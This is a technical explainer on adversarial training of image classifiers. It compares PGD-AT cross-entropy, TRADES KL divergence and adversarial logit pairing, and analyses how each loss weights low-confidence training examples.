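# Loss functions for adversarial training: cross-entropy, KL divergence and the weight given to low-confidence examples

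## What are adversarial training and a low-confidence example?

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, harder to fool. A small deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an ordinary network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In adversarial training, the developer creates such images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

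Adversarial training can use different loss functions. A loss function is a formula that scores how bad a prediction is, and training lowers that score. One family of losses compares the prediction on the altered image with the correct label. Another, of which TRADES is the best known, also measures how much the alteration changed the prediction. The choice matters a good deal for images where the network gives the correct class a low probability, and researchers disagree about whether these images should get more or less weight in training.

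### Bounded perturbations and the PGD attack

The problem has no solution unless the size of the change is limited. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. The usual limit uses the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A budget (ε) of 8/255 lets all of these numbers move up or down by at most 8 at the same time. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe such norm limits as the most common choice. Other researchers have studied rotations and smooth deformations, and the right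 set of perturbations depends on the application.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search inside that budget. It runs as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the clean image.
2. Holding the network's weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, i.e. whether the loss would rise or fall if that value rose slightly.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
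4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range. Return to step 2.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the pulling back, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. For example, a pixel with an original value of 120 might start at 117 after the random perturbation. If the loss rises with the pixel's value throughout, the first five steps raise it to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to the limit of 128, where it stays. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε instead.

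PGD may not find the worst perturbation available. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but their experiment doesn't rule out worse perturbations that PGD missed. Silva and Najafirad (2020) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that a heuristic attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a network that withstands it is not guaranteed to withstand a better one.

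### A minimisation over a maximisation

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, computes the loss on the results and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The attack then starts afresh on the next batch, against the updated network. Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every update, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training.

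This loop might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the perturbation depends on the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation does give a direction that lowers this loss, provided the loss is smooth and the maximisation is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway. Their version, which uses cross-entropy as the loss on the perturbed image, is called PGD-AT.

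### Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.67 = 0.41 if the first class is correct and −ln 0.09 = 2.41 if the third is. It approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

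Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. For distributions a and b over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that an attack on the image above lowers the first logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the others alone. The perturbed prediction is then 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the second class wins. The divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one is

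0.67 ln(0.67/0.21) + 0.24 ln(0.24/0.58) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.21) ≈ 0.47.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.43, so the order matters. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the clean prediction had been wrong, an identical perturbed prediction would still have given a divergence of zero.

The cross-entropy of the perturbed prediction equals its KL divergence from the one-hot label, a distribution with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. In the KL formula, the terms for the incorrect classes are multiplied by zero and drop out, which leaves 1 × ln(1/b_y) = −ln b_y, where b_y is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is the cross-entropy. The KL term in TRADES is also a divergence, but its target is the clean prediction instead of the label. The label stays fixed throughout training, while the clean prediction is the network's own output, which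 changes with every update and may be wrong.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how they mislead

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so the figure depends on which attacks are tried. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

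*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such figures comparable. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. The first maximises cross-entropy. The second maximises a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when all logits are scaled by the same factor, targeting each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and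 got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

The worst of those drops usually point to gradient masking, where a network withstands gradient-based attacks because its gradients are misleading, not because it is robust. One CIFAR-10 model in the same evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against the full set of attacks. High confidence alone can cause gradient masking. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is almost exactly 0, and the computer may round it to 0. Croce and Hein showed this on another model by dividing all its logits by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but turned PGD from an ineffective attack into a far more accurate test. A loss function that only changes a network's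 confidence can therefore raise its accuracy against a cross-entropy attack without making it more robust, which is a standing concern with any new weighting scheme.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year depended on masked gradients; they broke six completely and one partly. They listed five warning signs:

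- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, beat white-box attacks, which have full access to it;
- attacks without any size limit fail to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Many later papers took the absence of these signs as evidence that a defense does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, so the signs can suggest masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Athalye and colleagues believed that PGD-AT does not mask gradients, because their attacks did not refute the published claims about it.

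Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training, while performance on the perturbed training images keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and ended at 48.6%. A comparison between two losses can therefore depend on which checkpoint the researchers picked.

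### Three kinds of example behind one phrase

Let p be the probability that the network gives the labelled class on the clean image, and q the probability that it gives the same class on the perturbed version. In the worked example above p is 0.67 and q is 0.21. A low-confidence example is a training image with a low p. The literature often runs it together with images that have a low q, and these come in three kinds. The values here are made up for illustration:

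| Kind of example | p | q | Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong already when clean | 0.10 | 0.05 | wrong | wrong |
| Right, but near the boundary | 0.55 | 0.05 | right | wrong |
| Confident when clean, broken by the attack | 0.97 | 0.05 | right | wrong |

Cross-entropy on the perturbed image is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 in all three rows, so a loss can differ between them only if it also depends on the clean prediction.

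Strictly speaking, an adversarial example exists only for an input that the network classifies correctly before it is perturbed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* bases its method on this overlooked point. PGD-AT also perturbs images that the network already misclassifies when clean, which makes the wrong predictions worse. An image with a low p can still be classified correctly. With ten classes, for example, p = 0.3 is enough if no other class reaches 0.3. A p above 0.5 guarantees a correct prediction.

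*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has the closest published classification, which divides training images into five cases by their predicted class before and after the attack. Two cases cover images classified correctly when clean, where the attack either succeeds or fails. The other three cover images misclassified when clean, where the attack may leave the wrong prediction unchanged, change it to another wrong class, or change it to the correct one. The last of these became common when single-step training broke down. Because the scheme uses only predicted classes, not probabilities, the second and third rows of the table fall into the same case. TRADES is based on a similar two-way split. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the method, divides robust error into natural error, from images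 that are misclassified when clean, and boundary error, from images that are classified correctly until they are perturbed.

"Near the boundary" can refer to probability or to distance. Any image that an attack of size 8/255 breaks lies within 8/255 of the decision boundary in pixel space, even one with p = 0.97, around which the network's output changes very steeply. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses distance, giving more weight to images closer to the class boundary on the grounds that they are less robust. It estimates the distance by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction, but this estimate can be wrong. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an image on which plain PGD got stuck, so the count marked it as safe, while a version with momentum and a better choice of step broke it at the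 fifteenth step.

The term "hard" overlaps with "low-confidence" but doesn't mean the same thing. A hard example is one that models misclassify for much of training, so hardness describes the whole run, while p is measured at a single moment. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks images by their total errors over the run, although its toy model defines "hard" as close to the decision boundary. In a comparison of the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images with the 10,000 easiest, predictions on the hard ones were much further from the correct label, and the distance grew with the attack budget. But at the start of training every image, easy or hard, has a p of roughly 0.1. Late in training, the network began to fit the hard images under attack, which Lee and colleagues attribute to memorisation of the labels, so an image can end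 the run with a high p and still count among the hardest in the set.

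## What does each loss ask the model to do?

PGD-AT puts cross-entropy into the min-max objective from the previous section, so it trains the network to reduce the largest value of −ln q that an attack can find near each image, where q is the probability of the labelled class on the perturbed image. The clean image is only the centre of the attack's search, and Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, note that the objective never minimises the loss on it directly. Clean predictions improve anyway, because the clean image is also inside the budget. If the true maximum loss for an image is 0.5, its clean loss cannot exceed 0.5, so p, the probability of the labelled class on the clean image, is at least e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

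If the maximum loss is low enough, no attack within the budget can succeed. For example, if it is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the probability q of the correct class stays above one half for every allowed perturbation, so the prediction stays correct. Mądry and colleagues consider this guarantee one of the objective's main attractions, but it holds only for the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

A network that cannot reach a low loss on every input has to sacrifice performance on some of them, and the perturbation budget is the only setting in PGD-AT that affects this trade-off. In an extreme case, small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. TRADES adds a setting to control the trade-off.

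### Natural error and boundary error

The theory behind TRADES covers classification into two classes, with labels −1 and +1. The network produces a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction, so a prediction is correct when f(x)y > 0. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* writes the split of robust error into natural error and boundary error, mentioned above, as a sum. Boundary error here is the probability that the clean prediction is correct but the decision boundary lies within ε of the image:

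$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f).$$

The equation is exact because every image that counts towards robust error was either misclassified before the attack or classified correctly until the attack.

The paper illustrates the trade-off with inputs that are single numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into strips of width ε, and the true class alternates from one strip to the next. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips, where numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and the pattern repeats. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more likely class, labels every clean input correctly. But every input lies within 0.1 of a border between strips, so an attacker can move 0.13, which is positive, to 0.09, which the classifier labels negative. A classifier that always predicts positive is wrong on half the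 inputs, but no attack changes its prediction because it has no decision boundary.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Anyone who cares only about robust error should choose the constant classifier, which is useless for any other purpose.

The example makes the strong assumption that an attack of size ε can change the true class of the input, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object that people do not notice the perturbation in attacks on photographs, so a human can classify the images both accurately and robustly. They also found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows,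 which points to a shortage of data as a cause. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't explain the one observed on CIFAR-10.

### The surrogate bound

A network cannot be trained by minimising these error rates directly. An error count changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss φ(α), a smoother function of the product α = f(x)y that is large when the prediction is wrong. Examples are the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−α)).

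TRADES requires a classification-calibrated surrogate loss, which means that predicting the less likely label always gives a higher expected loss than the best score does. Suppose an input has label +1 with probability η. The expected surrogate loss at score α is ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α). Let H(η) be its lowest value over all scores, and H⁻(η) its lowest value over scores whose sign disagrees with the more likely label, counting a score of zero as disagreeing. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η is not exactly 1/2. For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. Among scores of zero or below, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1, which is 0.6 higher.

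These extra costs define a function ψ that links the surrogate loss to the error rate. Applying the inverse of ψ to the excess surrogate loss gives an upper bound on the excess error rate, where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess loss of 0.02 means an excess error of at most 0.02. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same excess loss means an excess error of at most 0.20.

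Theorem 3.1 of the paper then bounds the robust error. Let R*_nat be the lowest natural error that any classifier can achieve, R_φ(f) the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs and R*_φ its minimum. For any non-negative calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, any distribution of data, any classifier and any λ > 0,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right).$$

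In words, the robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by no more than the sum of two quantities. One measures how badly the classifier does on clean inputs, and the other how far an attack can make its score disagree with its own clean score. The argument has four steps:

1. Split the robust error into natural error and boundary error.
2. Bound the excess natural error with ψ⁻¹.
3. In the boundary error, drop the condition that the clean prediction is correct. This can only raise the probability. What remains is the probability that some perturbation flips the sign of the score, so that f(X)f(X') ≤ 0.
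4. Replace each flip by φ, which is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative. The logistic loss uses a logarithm to base 2 for this reason, since the natural logarithm would give only 0.69 at zero.

Step 3 removes the label from the boundary term. Boundary error counts only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, but the replacement term also covers images that the network already misclassifies. An attack that corrects a wrong prediction raises the replacement term just as much as one that makes a correct prediction wrong.

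For training, TRADES drops the constants and ψ⁻¹ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

In the example with the strips, a very large λ puts almost no penalty on disagreement and leads to the Bayes classifier. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes large enough to lead to the constant classifier instead.

### How tight the bound is

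Theorem 3.2 shows that, if φ also falls to zero for large positive arguments, no smaller bound of the same form holds for every distribution. For any gap θ between 0 and 1 and any positive tolerance ξ, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the robust error exceeds the best natural error by exactly θ and the excess surrogate loss is within ξ of the lowest value the bound allows. But the theorem only guarantees that such a case exists, so a developer cannot use it to work out how loose the bound is for a particular network on a particular set of photographs.

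The paper checks this on one easy problem, telling handwritten 1s from 3s in the MNIST data set, with a small network, the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The difference between the two sides was between 0.0059 and 0.0068 for four values of λ, which the paper presents as evidence that the bound is tight. But the left side was also small. At λ = 2, the robust accuracy was 99.43% and the best natural error 0%, so the left side was 0.0057 and the bound on the right side was about 0.0124, roughly twice as large.

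On CIFAR-10 the theorem no longer applies as stated, because the method that people use departs from it in several ways:

- CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the paper describes its extension beyond two classes as a heuristic.
- The theorem divides the argument of φ by λ. The multi-class objective divides the whole loss by λ, which makes 1/λ an ordinary multiplier, β.
- PGD finds a perturbation that may fall short of the worst one, so the measured disagreement can be too low to serve as an upper bound.
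- The theorem concerns averages over the whole distribution, while training uses a finite set of images.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that multi-class TRADES training sometimes produces networks with much higher accuracy against PGD than against AutoAttack, possibly because of gradient masking. The problem was more likely with small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and many classes. Neither theorem rules out such networks, since both assume the true maximum.

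### The TRADES algorithm

Write P for the network's full prediction on the clean image, i.e. the probabilities of all classes, and Q for its full prediction on the perturbed image. The probabilities p and q are the entries of P and Q for the labelled class. TRADES, in the form that most later work uses, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\right].$$

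The training loop below uses the CIFAR-10 settings from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

1. Start from random weights, or from a network that someone has already trained.
2. Read a batch of 128 images with their labels.
3. Make a copy of each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every value. This is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
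4. Compute the disagreement between the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the copy, and its gradient with respect to the copy's pixels.
5. Move every value of the copy by 0.007 in the direction that raises the disagreement, then pull back any value that has strayed more than 0.031 (about 8/255) from the original. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been ten moves.
6. Holding the copies fixed, compute the cross-entropy of the clean predictions with the labels and add β times the disagreement on the copies. Average over the batch, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update them.
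7. Return to step 2 until training converges.

The attack cannot start without the noise in step 3. Disagreement is at its minimum when the copy equals the original, so its gradient there is exactly zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, so the copy would stay where it is. PGD-AT does not have this problem, because the clean image is not normally a minimum of −ln q. A little noise is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-length step. The direction of the first step depends partly on the noise.

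The label enters only in step 6, in the cross-entropy on the clean image. For an image that the network classifies confidently and correctly, this makes little difference to the attack, because moving away from the clean prediction also means moving away from the label. The two attacks can part company when the clean prediction is wrong. Suppose that the correct class is the first of three and the clean prediction is 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Suppose also that the attack can reach only two other predictions:

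| Perturbed prediction | −ln q | KL from the clean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.93, 0.05 | 3.91 | 0.11 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The PGD-AT attack selects the prediction in the upper row, which is even more wrong than the clean prediction. The TRADES attack selects the one in the lower row, which is correct. The KL term then penalises this correct prediction because it differs from the incorrect clean one. In the TRADES loss, only the cross-entropy on the clean image uses the correct label.

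TRADES needs the cross-entropy term because the KL term alone has a trivial solution. A network that gives the same prediction for every input, like the constant classifier on the strips, has a divergence of zero everywhere. With the cross-entropy included, TRADES reaches a total loss of zero only if p = 1 and no perturbation changes the prediction, so that q = 1 as well. PGD-AT has the same ideal solution. When a network falls short of it, the two methods spread the remaining error differently, and β shifts that balance in TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who devised TRADES, recommend values of β between 1 and 10 in the notes to their code. Larger values give more robust but less accurate networks.

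Settings outside the loss function also affect robust accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the TRADES code with the PGD-AT code of Rice and colleagues. TRADES starts its attack from Gaussian noise, while PGD-AT starts from uniform noise across the whole budget. During the attack, TRADES runs batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values, with stored averages, while PGD-AT uses the statistics of the current batch. The two also use different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10 these settings could change robust accuracy by 5%, so running each method with its original code doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

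### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL divergence in the code

The paper writes the disagreement term as a general loss L(f(X), f(X')) between two predictions and names cross-entropy as its choice for L. The released code computes KL divergence instead. Cross-entropy between two predictions is

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln Q_i = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \mathrm{H}(P), \qquad \mathrm{H}(P) = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i,$$

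where H(P) is the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. In the worked example from the previous section, the attack changed a prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The divergence is 0.474, the entropy 0.832 and the cross-entropy 1.306.

Both versions produce the same attack. The attack changes only the perturbed image, which does not affect the entropy of the clean prediction, so the gradients with respect to the pixels are identical at every step.

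Training is different because a weight update also changes the clean prediction. Compared with the KL version, the cross-entropy version adds β times the entropy of the clean prediction to the objective, which rewards confident clean predictions whether or not they are correct. If the clean prediction is 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 and the first class is correct, the easiest way to reduce the entropy is to raise 0.80 further, even though the label loss favors the first class. The KL version has no such reward, because KL is zero whenever the attack leaves the prediction unchanged. Cross-entropy in that case equals the entropy of the clean prediction, which is 0.832 in the worked example.

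The choice of loss also affects the link with the theorem. Step 4 of the argument needs a penalty with a fixed minimum for every flipped prediction, which KL divergence does not provide. If an attack changes a two-class prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class flips but the divergence is only 0.0008. The cross-entropy between the same predictions is 0.694, and for two classes it is always at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693 (1 with base-2 logarithms) when the predicted class changes. The KL divergence in the code avoids rewarding confidence but loses this minimum, which the cross-entropy in the paper's formula keeps.

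The order of the arguments in the code is easy to misread. The original TRADES code uses the software library PyTorch, whose *KLDivLoss* function takes the logarithms of the model's probabilities first and the target probabilities second. A user's PyTorch version of the TRADES attack loop, posted in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, passes the perturbed prediction first and the clean prediction second. It therefore computes KL(P‖Q), with the clean prediction as the target, even though the mathematical notation lists the clean prediction first. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, also passes the perturbed prediction first. The paper allows developers to swap the two predictions, but this would give a different loss.

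The weight update also depends on whether the gradient flows through the clean prediction. Detaching a quantity in code means treating it as a constant. Torchattacks detaches the clean prediction and the forum version does not, but this makes no difference to an attack, which takes gradients only with respect to the perturbed pixels. It affects the weight update because the weights θ determine both the clean and the adversarial predictions. The update in the paper differentiates the whole loss with respect to θ, and the released training function likewise leaves the clean prediction attached.

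An update can therefore lower the KL term in two ways. It can move the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, which is the purpose of the method, or it can move the clean prediction towards the perturbed one. In the worked example, the second change would lower p from 0.67 towards 0.21, and the cross-entropy on the clean image counteracts it. In the example where the attack corrected a wrong answer, the second change helps because it moves the clean prediction towards the correct class. Detaching the clean prediction prevents this change. It also makes the entropy a constant, so KL and cross-entropy then have the same gradient. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* similarly notes that part of the KL gradient has no effect in distillation, where one network learns from the fixed predictions of another.

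### Adversarial logit pairing

TRADES was not the first method to tie the clean and perturbed outputs together. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that ordinary adversarial training tells the network that an image and its perturbed copy share a label, but not that the two are more alike than any other pair from the same class. Their loss adds this information. With z for the vector of logits and γ for the weight of the pairing term, it amounts to

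$$-\ln p - \ln q + \gamma\, D\big(z(x), z(x')\big),$$

where D is a loss based on the L2 distance, i.e. the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. The cross-entropy part covers a batch of clean and perturbed images together.

| Method | Term for the clean image | Term for the perturbed image | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | none | cross-entropy with the label | lower q |
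| TRADES | cross-entropy with the label | KL divergence from the clean prediction | change the prediction |
| Logit pairing | cross-entropy with the label | cross-entropy with the label, plus distance from the clean logits | lower q, or on ImageNet reach a chosen wrong class |

Two sets of logits can be far apart and still give nearly the same predictions. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, but with three classes the L2 distance is about 5.2. If the logits are 10, 0 and 0, lowering the first to 5 reduces its probability only from 0.9999 to 0.987. The KL divergence is about 0.013, but the L2 distance is 5. Logit pairing therefore penalises differences that don't change the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues warn users of their code that the disagreement loss should be classification-calibrated, "in contrast to the L2 loss used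 in Adversarial Logit Pairing".

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% white-box accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and perturbed images, but without the pairing term, reached 3.9%. Both figures are for targeted attacks, which try to produce one chosen wrong class, with at most ten steps. Engstrom and colleagues then attacked the released model with more steps. Going from 20 to 100 steps reduced its accuracy considerably, and with up to 1,000 steps its accuracy fell to 0.6% and the attack produced the chosen wrong class in 98.6% of cases. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

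Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. This may explain why the short attacks failed, since gradient attacks still succeeded when given more steps. The original paper had already reported that pairing the logits of random clean images, usually from different classes, also gave high accuracy under attack on two simpler data sets, MNIST and SVHN. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the network was just learning to produce smaller logits, and on MNIST a direct penalty on the size of the logits worked better than this random pairing. At least some of the apparent benefit of pairing may therefore not have come from matching an image to its perturbed copy.

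It is unclear which part of this model's design caused its collapse. Engstrom and colleagues list the loss on clean images and targeted attacks during training as departures from PGD-AT. The loss on clean images cannot be the whole explanation, because TRADES has one too, and the strongest attacks on Zhang and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model lowered its robust accuracy only from 56.6% to 52.9%. The targeted attacks and the L2 distance are other possible causes, but the experiments did not test them separately.

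### Images without labels

The KL term compares two outputs of the same network, so a developer can compute it for an unlabelled image. The TRADES paper points out that this makes the method easy to extend to unlabelled data, with cross-entropy computed on the labelled images and the KL term on both labelled and unlabelled ones. PGD-AT cannot use unlabelled images in this way because both its attack and its training loss need the correct class.

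On an unlabelled image, the KL term rewards a stable prediction even if it is wrong. In robust self-training, a developer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, then uses its predictions as the missing labels when training the robust network on the unlabelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, this method achieves the best possible robust error without raising the standard error. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled photographs, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every labelled-set size they tested. The gains were greatest for the smallest sets, where adversarial training alone had reduced clean accuracy the most.

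## How hard does each loss push on an example the model is unsure of?

When a network falls short of the ideal solution that PGD-AT and TRADES share, the two losses direct training towards different images. The push on an example is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the logit of the labelled class. If the gradient is −0.4, a small rise in the logit lowers the loss at a rate of 0.4 per unit, and gradient descent moves to raise the logit in proportion. PGD-AT pushes only the logit for the perturbed image. TRADES also pushes the logit for the clean image, which both of its terms affect.

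The worked cases and thresholds below are calculated from gradient formulas given in several papers, using made-up values of p and q. They show how the losses behave on a given image, but not how often such images occur in training.

### Cross-entropy

Let z′ stand for the logits of the perturbed image and y for the labelled class. By the definition of softmax,

$$-\ln q = -z'_y + \ln \sum_i e^{z'_i}.$$

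As the labelled logit rises, the first term changes at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of e^(z′_y) divided by the sum, which is q. The gradient is therefore q − 1, and PGD-AT pushes the perturbed logit up by 1 − q. By the same calculation for the clean image, the cross-entropy term in TRADES pushes the clean logit up by 1 − p.

Both pushes are largest where the network gives the label the least probability, and neither can exceed 1. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), which concerns the fine-tuning of language models, derives the same formula but objects that cross-entropy pushes equally hard whether a low probability means that the model has not yet learned something valid or that the training target conflicts with what it has learned. The same problem arises in image classification, where the label "cat" may get a low probability because the cat is half hidden or because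 the photograph actually shows a dog.

### The KL term on the perturbed image

For the perturbed logits, the clean prediction P acts as a fixed target. The part of KL(P‖Q) that depends on z′ is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. Because the probabilities in P add up to 1, it simplifies to

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln Q_i = -\sum_i P_i z'_i + \ln\sum_i e^{z'_i}.$$

The derivative of the KL term with respect to the perturbed logit of the labelled class is q − p. With the multiplier β, the term therefore pushes that logit up by β(p − q), whatever the number of classes. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state this result for adversarial training in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, along with the gradient for the clean logits.

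*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) writes both the PGD-AT and TRADES losses as KL divergences. Leaving β aside, the push in each case is the target probability minus q. The target is 1 for PGD-AT and p for TRADES, so the PGD-AT formula is the special case where p = 1.

Since q cannot be negative, the KL term's push, β(p − q), cannot exceed βp. For β = 6 and p = 0.10, that limit is 0.60 however far the attack lowers q, while the PGD-AT push approaches 1 as q approaches 0.

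The three kinds of example from the first section all had q = 0.05, with clean probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.97. PGD-AT pushes the perturbed logit up by 0.95 in every case. With β = 6, the KL term pushes it up by 0.30 for the image the network already misclassified, 3.00 for the one near the boundary and 5.52 for the one it classified confidently.

The KL push exceeds the PGD-AT push only if

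$$q < \frac{\beta p - 1}{\beta - 1} \qquad (\beta > 1).$$

When p is 1/β or less, the KL term can't push the perturbed logit harder than PGD-AT does, whatever the value of q. For β = 6, this applies to every image with p below about 0.17. The experiments in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* used both β = 1 and β = 6. At β = 1 the KL push is p − q, which is never more than 1 − q, so PGD-AT pushes at least as hard on every image.

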